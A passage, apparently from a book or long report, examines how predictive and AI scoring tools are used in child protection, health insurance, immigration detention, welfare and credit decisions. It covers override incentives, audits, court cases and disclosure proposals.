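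Staff in the larger Colorado trial didn't move towards the score either, though that trial looks more successful than this one. Eiermann and colleagues measured whether staff changed their minds, while Grimon and Mills measured what later happened to the children. The timing also differed. Douglas County told staff to look at the score only after making a first assessment, whereas the other county's teams saw it before they settled on a response. Seeing the score early may help staff decide what to discuss, while seeing it late may only give them something to disagree with, but neither trial tested this.

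In a third western county, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-scoring families and to choose less intrusive responses for some others. The effects were small and faded with time. Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't check whether morning and afternoon meetings had been comparable before the tool arrived, because the county hadn't reliably recorded which session handled each report in that period.

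Supervisors in Northampton County did act on high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals. When the score was available, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more often went into foster care. Racial gaps didn't widen measurably. Later maltreatment reports fell, but part of the fall may have come from moving children out of the homes that had prompted the reports.

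### Does removal measure harm?

An agency and a court decide whether to remove a child from home, so a model that predicts removal may reflect their habits in making that decision as well as the danger to the child. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily, those families will have longer files.

The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the clearest signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. Predicting another report would probably be worse, because reports depend on who is watching the family. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% with the score and those from people in education rose by 7.6%, though both changes could be due to chance.

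Hospital records provide a test of the score that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions. In the trial's control group, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, and this held across the main racial and income groups. The score therefore contains information about harm. The trial also showed that giving staff this information probably reduced the harm, an effect that most evaluations of decision systems can't show.

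Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, because much neglect never leads to one and many injuries are accidents. Parents who fear the agency might also avoid hospitals, although the trial found no significant fall in visits overall. Hospital data also don't measure how an investigation affects a family that didn't need one. The trial couldn't show whether courts removed the right children. Courts removed only 2% of the sample, and the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals as statistically significant.

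Better hospital outcomes also don't give families a way to contest their scores. In Colorado, the full list of possible inputs is public, but the county and the designers agreed not to disclose which ones the model uses. Staff saw no reasons for an individual score, so they couldn't have explained it to a parent. The score there was only advice, and the law required other evidence before an investigation. Being able to contest a score matters more in Allegheny County, where an outdated or mistaken record could push a family's score above 17 and make an investigation the default.

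### What was different about Colorado

Risk scores have helped judges less. In Virginia, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that felony defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges remained lenient towards young defendants, whose age was a major reason for their high scores. This leniency may have been justified, since many people consider the young less culpable, but it removed much of the expected gain. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode recommendations to release moderate-risk defendants without cash bail more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

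Staff in the Colorado trial could also override the score as they liked, but legal, financial and time limits let them investigate only about three reports in ten. Child-protection agencies usually have a reason to investigate too much, because a death after a dismissed report brings public blame and a needless visit rarely does. In Colorado the number of visits was roughly fixed, so visiting one more family because of a worrying score generally meant not visiting another.

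The developers had also designed the tool around needs staff had expressed, and local partners had agreed which inputs it could use. Training covered cases where following the score would be wrong, and nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it. Unlike HMRC when it matched travel records, the agency had no savings target that depended on the score's results. All these conditions were present in a single county, so the trial can't show which of them mattered, or whether the score would have helped without them.

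The score also addressed an easier problem than those in the fraud cases. Staff already wanted to find children in danger, which was the agency's purpose, but had too little time to read the case files. The score didn't have to overcome a budget or a manager's target that rewarded staff for doing something else.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could keep staff paying attention to such tools by presuming that high-scoring reports need an investigation unless the team gives a reason not to investigate. That might make the benefits last longer, but it would also let whoever sets the threshold decide how often staff have to justify their own judgment.

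## When managers control the override: health insurance, detention and job-seeker scoring

Staff in the Colorado child-protection trial could ignore the risk score without penalty. Many organisations formally give their staff the same freedom but make it hard to use. Managers may judge staff by how closely their decisions match the tool's advice. They may demand a written reason for departing from the advice but none for following it, or assign so many cases that nobody has time to disagree. These practices make the advice work much like an order, even though no manager has told staff to follow it.

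Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. If she overrides it and is right, she gains *B*, perhaps a manager's thanks or a clear conscience. If she overrides it and is wrong, she takes blame *D*. Either way the paperwork costs her *c*. If she follows the recommendation, nobody blames her whatever happens. She will override it only if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*D* > *c*, or

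*p* > (*D* + *c*) / (*B* + *D*).

When *B* and *D* are both 10 and there is no paperwork, she overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If the blame rises to 30 and the paperwork burden is 4, she must be 85% sure the tool is wrong before she overrides it. If the paperwork burden is as large as her possible gain from overriding, she never overrides.

### A forecast becomes a target

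nH Predict is a program that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover older Americans at public expense. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation. The program compares them with the records of six million earlier patients and produces an expected length of stay.

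Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023 articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Several former employees told them that it had helped them understand patients' needs, and that the problem was how managers used it after UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents, the company's 2022 target for coordinators was to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the new target allowed them less than 101 days in total.

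A coordinator could therefore give one patient longer if another went home early. But patients recover at different speeds, and a margin that narrow leaves little room for bad luck. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, and a coordinator has *n* patients with a forecast of *m* days each. If the days they really need vary independently around the forecast with a standard deviation of *σ*, the chance that she exceeds a margin *τ* by luck alone is

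1 − Φ(*τm*√*n* / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 patients, a forecast of 17 days and a standard deviation of 8, she would miss the 3% target about 26% of the time and the 1% target about 42% of the time, while giving every patient exactly the care they needed. To be 95% sure of meeting the 1% target, she would have to end stays more than a day too early on average.

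NaviHealth replied that the target used company-wide data and was only one of several measures of performance. Over many thousands of patients, luck would nearly cancel out, so a company-wide target would be a fair way to notice stays drifting away from the forecasts. But the same target applied to one employee rewards her for cutting care short. The 1% figure, however, appeared in a document listing an individual coordinator's goals. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom the company fired in 2023, said her supervisors had held her to it. The company also faulted her for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Another coordinator had a caseload of 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week.

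When a patient appealed against a denial, which usually added several days to the stay, managers asked the coordinator what had gone wrong. If a nurse thought a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document suggested replying that the forecast already allowed for severity and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?"

Ross and Herman relied on a small number of former employees, but the documents are good evidence that the target existed. The documents are weaker evidence of how many patients it harmed. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping people longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. So some of the shorter stays probably moved care closer to its stated purpose. A paper by naviHealth executives reported savings of more than 20% per episode of care, but the company had published no study of how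 well its forecasts worked in practice.

Length of stay is also a flawed label for training the forecast. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the health-spending algorithm, pointed out that it "is not some biological variable", since people also leave when their money or insurance runs out. NaviHealth's database includes earlier Medicare Advantage patients. If an insurer ended their stays early and a developer fits new forecasts to those stays, the new forecasts will predict shorter stays and the earlier denials will look normal.

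### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, contains the company's fullest defence. It says coordinators may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a stay is still necessary refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the filing, coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review a stay, and they haven't used it to decide on admissions since May 2023.

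Even if this division of labour is exactly as UnitedHealth describes, the target could still cause denials. A coordinator can approve more days herself, which worsens her own figures, or refer the case to a physician, who may deny it. The target can therefore influence which patients' cases reach a physician, and the forecast influences when, even if the physician never looks at it. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 to one.

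There is also some evidence that physicians looked at the forecast. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned the company, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, when asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. Her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying for her care on the 17th day. In 2021, coordinators complained that reviewers were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it trains reviewers to read every document.

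Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate to their complaint. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of them appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would still know almost nothing about the other 9,980 denials.

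In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. Those claims turn on who made the decisions, which is a narrower question than whether patients got the care they needed. UnitedHealth might win by showing that a physician decided every denial, regardless of what determined which cases the physician saw.

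The next stage of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth may produce better evidence than interviews. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, its internal AI review board, and how it paid, assessed and disciplined coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the code or data. The order also covers records from before 2019, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool.

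The same order cites a finding from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. Post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals, where naviHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. It could reflect stricter management in general, of which the tool was one part.

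No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth let the program decide. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

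Federal regulators have restricted the practice since 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers may still use software to predict the length of a patient's stay, but they can't end coverage on the prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first. The rule doesn't stop an insurer from measuring that clinician's colleagues against the prediction.

### Paying reviewers for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has the opposite incentive problem because it pays doctors for each procedure and, until recently, rarely required them to get approval first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states. For more than a dozen services, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors there must either request approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to help assess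 the requests.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company can earn a fee when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, but earns nothing for an approval. To set the fee, CMS takes the service's average cost in the region and applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. A clinician must review every refusal, doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company loses the fee if the refusal is later overturned.

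The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS and obtained records showing that a poor quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. A company that properly refuses 1,000 requests and earns $1,000 for each would make $1 million. If it also refused 1,000 valid requests and doctors got 600 of those reversed, it would be paid for 1,400 refusals. After a 10% penalty, it would still receive $1.26 million, less the cost of handling the extra reviews. The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty. But the clinician who serves as the human check works for a company that earns more when she agrees with a refusal.

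In the first three months, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusal. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Another company, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. The delays and automatic approvals are weak evidence about the AI's judgment, but a patient left in pain for weeks is harmed even if the request is eventually approved.

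The pilot did reduce the use of the services it covered. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA. Over the first six months, relative to other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely explanation. CMS had chosen the targeted services because they often do patients little good, so part of the fall was probably a correction, but part may have been delayed treatment or doctors giving up on valid requests. The counts don't show how many of the missing injections would have relieved a patient's pain.

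### Removing the option to release

An organisation that dislikes a tool's advice can also change the tool. By 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people facing deportation, was using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. Officers entered facts such as a person's criminal record and family ties. The program rated the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and it could recommend detention, recommend release or leave the decision to a supervisor. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the program in 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release.

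The clearest figures come from data on the agency's New York office that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people whom the assessment rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. The assessment was evidently still rating people as low risk, since the 3% is a share of those people.

We can't attribute all of this to the software edit. President Trump had ordered stricter detention in January 2017, and officers following that order might have stopped releasing people even with the old program. But removing the recommendation meant that an officer who wanted to release someone could no longer cite the program in support, which raised *D* in the earlier inequality.

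The law required officers to consider each person's circumstances. An elected government may change its detention policy, and the old recommendation arguably obstructed the new policy, but the new policy still had to meet that requirement. In March 2020, in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a federal judge found that the New York office had probably adopted an unlawful policy of releasing almost nobody, and ordered it to stop while the case continued. The form still included questions about family ties and a calculated risk, which made the decisions look more individual than they were.

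### Clerks who almost never disagreed

Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people in 2014. A clerk at the job centre asked each person 24 questions, and a program used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. The profile was officially advice, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. It attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the program was objective.

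A low override rate doesn't prove there is a problem, because staff have no reason to change good advice. But if the program chose the wrong profile for one person in ten, clerks would have corrected fewer than 6% of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. The official count would also miss cases where a clerk got a different profile by entering different answers. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis for collecting the data.

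### Laws that require a human

Many governments rely on a person like the Polish clerk as their main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. Only seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". None of these seven defines the word precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant information.

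Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert or miss a problem because no alert appeared. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, as those in Kentucky did, but often to detain people whose scores supported release. Green concludes that such policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate and shift the blame onto junior staff.

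Newer experiments have had more mixed results. In three Dutch survey experiments published in 2023, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's when the advice conflicted with other evidence. The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't find this effect. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) tested a mock policing system on Dutch police officers, who followed recommendations that fitted their own judgment. Explaining the recommendations didn't increase the officers' trust in them.

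If officials mostly accept advice they already agree with, a good tool will correct few of their prejudices and a bad one will do less damage. Participants in these experiments, however, had no supervisor counting their overrides. According to the former employees, naviHealth coordinators saw that forecasts were wrong and said so, but their managers made it risky to override the forecasts, so better training in spotting errors wouldn't have helped.

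Defenders of human oversight can therefore reply that it works when staff have time, information and protection. The child protection trial supports them, and so does a study of Allegheny County that Green himself cites. A technical fault there gave some families wrong scores. Call screeners could also see the allegation and the family's records, and they overrode many of the wrong scores. These are favourable cases from one field, and they don't show that the same conditions would be enough in an agency with a savings target.

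Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that its staff can oversee an algorithm effectively before adopting it, and the public would have to approve the plan. An agency could gather some of that evidence by putting known errors into real caseloads, counting how many the staff noticed, and correcting the rest before they affected anyone. The test would need to keep the usual caseloads and performance targets, since staff with more time and no targets might catch errors they would normally let through. The proposal covers government agencies, so it would not bind a private insurer directly. But Medicare pays for the plans that use nH Predict and hires the companies that run WISeR, and it could make such a test a condition of both.

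## Appeals, courts and audits: who discovers that a system serves the wrong aim

Most organisations wait for people to complain rather than testing their staff with known errors. Complaints are a poor way to find mistakes that save the organisation money.

### Why convenient errors last

Someone who wrongly loses a benefit has to realise that the decision was a mistake, believe that an appeal could succeed, find the documents and meet the deadline. A borrower who is wrongly rejected may never find out, because she sees the refusal but not the reason for it. People who receive money by mistake rarely complain either, but the organisation looks for these errors itself by auditing payments, studying defaults and investigating frauds it missed. It therefore learns of many more cases in which it was too lenient than cases in which it was too harsh. If it adjusts its system to remove the errors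 it knows about, the system becomes harsher.

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the rule behind it stays in force unless someone with authority over the rule learns of the result and wants to act on it. An agency can protect a bad rule by conceding to the few claimants who appeal, because a conceded case never reaches a judge who could rule for everyone. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the scheme continued. HMRC noticed the problems with its child benefit checks only when telephone calls surged.

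Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to connect the cases. One refused claimant can't tell whether she was unlucky or whether the system refuses most people like her, because she would need to compare thousands of files that only the organisation holds.

### A test for self-serving errors

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose using the pattern of a system's errors to decide how much its owner must reveal. They treat the public as the principal and government agencies as its agents. Firms that decide on credit, jobs or housing are also agents, because the law gives them duties to the public. An agent's interests can diverge from the public's when it designs the system, because a cheap or convenient proxy may make mistakes that harm other people. They can also diverge when someone asks to see the design, because disclosure may bring lawsuits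 and embarrassment.

Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 benefit claims, half of them from eligible people, and each gets 90% right. A wrongful refusal does €3,000 of harm to a family, and a wrongful payment costs the public the €1,000 benefit.

| | Strict system | Generous system |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 900 | 100 |
| Ineligible people paid | 100 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
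| Total benefits paid | €4.2 million | €5.8 million |
| Total harm from errors | €2.8 million | €1.2 million |

A system that made no mistakes would pay out €5 million. An agency judged on spending would prefer the strict system, even though it does more than twice the harm of the generous one. The agency's own records might not reveal that harm. If 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal and win, and auditors find 80% of the wrongful payments, the agency will have 45 wrongful refusals and 80 wrongful payments on file, so the strict system will look too generous.

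Lopsided errors can also be justified. In this example the better system is the one that makes fewer of the more harmful mistakes, so the strict one would probably be better if the claims were applications to practise surgery. Cofone and Strandburg mention criminal trials, where the traditional legal principle is that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. With food stamps, they think wrongly refusing a family almost certainly does more harm than wrongly helping one. An imbalance may also be reasonable if one kind of error is much cheaper to prevent, or if a rough first sift avoids an expensive second stage. It becomes suspicious when it benefits the organisation and nobody can give a public reason for it.

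Gaps between groups are a further warning sign. An overall error rate of 10% can conceal a rate of 3% for one group and 35% for another, if the second group makes up about a fifth of the applicants. Two groups can also have the same error rate but suffer different errors. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had about the same error rate for Black and White defendants. But it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend, and more often wrongly predicted that White defendants wouldn't. Such a gap justifies asking for an explanation, but it doesn't prove a bad motive, because it can also arise when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Amsterdam couldn't equalise all its error measures for the same mathematical reason.

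Cofone and Strandburg's proposal would require organisations to publish their error rates and the distribution of their decisions across groups whenever the decisions matter to society. Neither figure would help a competitor copy the model or an applicant cheat it. A strong imbalance or gap would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the organisation would have to justify the pattern or reveal more in stages. It might first publish its data sources and the system's objective, then show the code or the model to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court under a confidentiality order. Cofone and Strandburg also treat missing figures as a warning sign, and suggest that regulators might ban a system if the organisation never measured its errors.

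Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game the system or that rivals would steal it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an accurate test is usually hard to game. A charity that hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years can safely publish that rule, since hardly anyone would do all that just to get the job. A rule that required only one ten-hour stint would be easy to exploit, but it would also be a poor test with few trade secrets worth protecting. Fear of gaming is most plausible for moderately accurate systems, where publishing the details could help cheats but could also help honest people correct the system's mistakes about them.

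Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to be symmetrical, but this depends on whether one compares the number of errors or the error rates. If 8,000 of 10,000 claimants are eligible and a system gets 10% of decisions wrong in each group, it will refuse 800 eligible people and pay 200 ineligible ones. The counts make the system look harsh even though the error rates are equal. A regulator would need the counts to measure the harm and the rates to judge the design.

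Establishing which decisions were wrong is harder. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases intensively, or at least using the developer's test data. Test data are inadequate for a misaligned organisation, because they may contain the same flawed label the model was trained on. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending would have passed such a test. A review of cases would be much harder to manipulate if the reviewers chose the cases at random and had nothing to gain from the result.

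### Bias in a model and bias in a mind

Outsiders can examine a model if they get access to it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that this makes discrimination by a model easier to prove than discrimination by people. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why she preferred one candidate. Statistics often can't settle whether she discriminated. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications were plausibly relevant, there are too few cases to show that the firm treated similar applicants differently.

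An investigator can test a model by changing one detail of an application and running it again. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, the procedure that builds the screener from past cases. People make the important choices in the trainer, where they decide which past cases to include, which inputs to allow and which outcome to predict. A police force that ranks recruits by the arrests they are likely to make leaves a written record that it values arrests, perhaps above good relations with residents. The records can also show each time a staff member overrode the score.

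These advantages depend on the organisation storing the training data and every component of the system, and letting others experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect. Some systems are retrained so often that their owners keep no usable copy of the version that made a particular decision.

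Earlier cases support both the argument and its condition. Journalists ran this experiment on Rotterdam's welfare model, but with training data that the city had disclosed by accident. The researchers who found the flaw in the hospital algorithm also had unusual access. An investigator who has the model may still lack the power to change it. Critics could work out Robodebt's arithmetic by hand, yet the government defended the scheme for years.

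### Letting courts check the substance

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) thinks AI could help the people who do have that power. American judges can rarely redo an agency's science, so they mostly check whether it followed the right procedure, kept a record and gave reasons. Agencies respond by producing more paperwork. One recent change to an air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

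Caputo suggests that AI could make it much easier to examine what an agency decided and why. A legislator's staff could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and see how changing them affects the result. An auditing model could read every benefit decision, whereas human auditors read only a sample. In time, research on the inner workings of neural networks might let auditors compare the reasons an AI system gives with the computation that produced its decision, a comparison they can't make for a human official. Caputo calls this possibility speculative.

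He proposes three legal changes that agencies could begin to carry out with existing technology. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important AI system. The dossier would record what the system decides, where its data came from, how often it makes mistakes for different groups, how the agency tests and monitors it, who is responsible for it and what the supplier refuses to disclose. It would also show whether the staff who may override the system ever do.

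The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever it made a material change to the model. A change would be material if it substantially altered the decisions, the factors behind them or the people affected. That definition would surely have covered ICE's removal of the release recommendation from its detention software, which the public learned about only a year later.

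Finally, courts would apply "deference to audit". If an agency had kept its dossier, tested its system and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed. Auditors could include the agency's own unit, the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and a central office for the riskiest systems.

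Deference could backfire when an agency is misaligned. If the audit measures accuracy on the agency's own proxy, the agency can pass while refusing eligible people, and the people it harms will face a judge who presumes the system works. Caputo would make agencies state the value judgements behind their error rates, which helps, but the audit also needs a measure of error that the agency didn't choose. The rule about material changes also has a gap, because an agency can do as much damage by changing what staff do with the output as by changing the model.

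Caputo says his plan would fail if the cost of auditing rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then become one more layer of paperwork. Nobody has yet run such a regime, so there is no evidence either way.

### Safer, or only quieter

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that AI may make an organisation's failures harder to see without making them rarer. Niu starts from imperial China, where the emperor kept the final decision but couldn't read everything sent to him. The officials who sorted the reports and drafted the replies gained much of the real power. A language model that finds documents, summarises them and drafts a decision is in a similar position. An official can sign a polished draft in a minute, but would need hours to reconstruct the file behind it. The organisation may also become good at smoothing over complaints, so fewer mistakes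 cross what Niu calls the "legibility threshold" and become public.

Niu tests this with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The study compares each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, with whether a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. The database is compiled largely from press reports. A 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A different statistical model gave a clearer result but could use only six of the countries. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per head.

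These results are weak evidence for the theory. The index measures whether people can use government services online, not how much officials use AI, and 80 country-years are too few to rule out other explanations. Niu also concedes that the data can't show whether a government makes fewer mistakes or its mistakes just attract less notice.

The mechanism is more convincing than the statistics. At naviHealth, for example, the forecast and the target built on it could affect a case before any physician saw it. Niu's remedy is to make organisations log what their systems leave out, including documents that a search found but didn't pass on. Caputo's dossier could easily include these logs. The two disagree mainly about what happens by default, and much depends on who operates the AI that reads the files. Legislators with their own model could question an agency's record, but if they rely on the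 agency's model, they may get a fluent summary of what the agency wants them to know. Caputo recognises this risk and suggests that an independent body check samples of the explanations.

### South Africa's relief grant

Two sets of court cases test these arguments, though neither involves a language model. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, or about $23. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated the result of automated checks as final. The software searched bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and it could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received on behalf of someone else.

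In 2022 about 5.6 million people were getting the grant, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands. SERI, the legal institute that represents the scheme's challengers, says at least 16 million people should qualify. In March 2023 about 14 million people applied and the government approved 8.3 million. Anyone applying Cofone and Strandburg's test would have questioned the bank check at once, because treating loans as income can only turn eligible people away, and every refusal saves the government money.

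Appeals did little to correct this. They were also online and excluded relevant new evidence, so a claimant with an outdated record could be judged on the same record again. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers put the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. These figures come from one side of the case, but if 33% of 1,000 people who appealed had been wrongly refused, a proper review would have approved about 330 of them, while a 99% rejection rate would have let in only ten. A manager who looked only at the appeal results would have concluded that the software was nearly always right. Niu worries about this kind of false reassurance. In Michigan, by contrast, the judges who heard appeals rejected most of the fraud findings.

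The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. IEJ's own account, *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), reports that the judge found the bank and database checks unlawful and designed to exclude eligible people. He ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, adds that people must be able to present new evidence when they appeal. As the optimists would predict, the challengers could contest the government's method for everyone at once because it was written into published regulations. They could not have challenged millions of separate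 decisions by clerks in the same way.

The ruling has so far changed little for claimants. The government appealed, which ordinarily suspends a court order in South Africa. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people receive the grant, which is still R370. The case has also delayed a permanent income-support policy, because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment.

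The state has a serious defence. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the state's lawyer told the court some 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the software with human checks would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said that they could appeal. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The grant was digital from the start, so nobody can compare the software with clerks doing the same job, and clerks might never have reached so many people. But the state could keep an automated first check and make the right of appeal meaningful by letting people correct the result with new evidence.

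Niu's theory explains the reassuring appeal figures better than it explains the delay. The failure has been public since at least 2023, but a dispute over money has kept the rules in place since then, and better audits wouldn't settle it.

### The European court on credit scores

The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Credit agencies could argue that they only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked Schufa how it had scored her, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would owe her an explanation, and it couldn't explain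 how Schufa had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, a credit agency whose scores effectively settle applications needs a legal exception, such as the person's explicit consent, and must provide safeguards. The ruling didn't ban scoring, and it left a German court to decide whether German law already supplied a valid exception. Schufa responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own, which makes the dispute about how much lenders rely on it. A bank could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision. If she almost never disagrees with the score, a claimant will need records of her overrides to prove that the score decided the case.

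In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to a clear account of how the agency had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. Finding that out takes an experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues said one can run on a model but not on a manager.

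The Austrian ruling also weakened trade secrecy as a defence. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, and the court held that such a blanket exclusion breaks EU law. An agency that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Cofone and Strandburg cite the case as an example of disclosure to a trusted third party.

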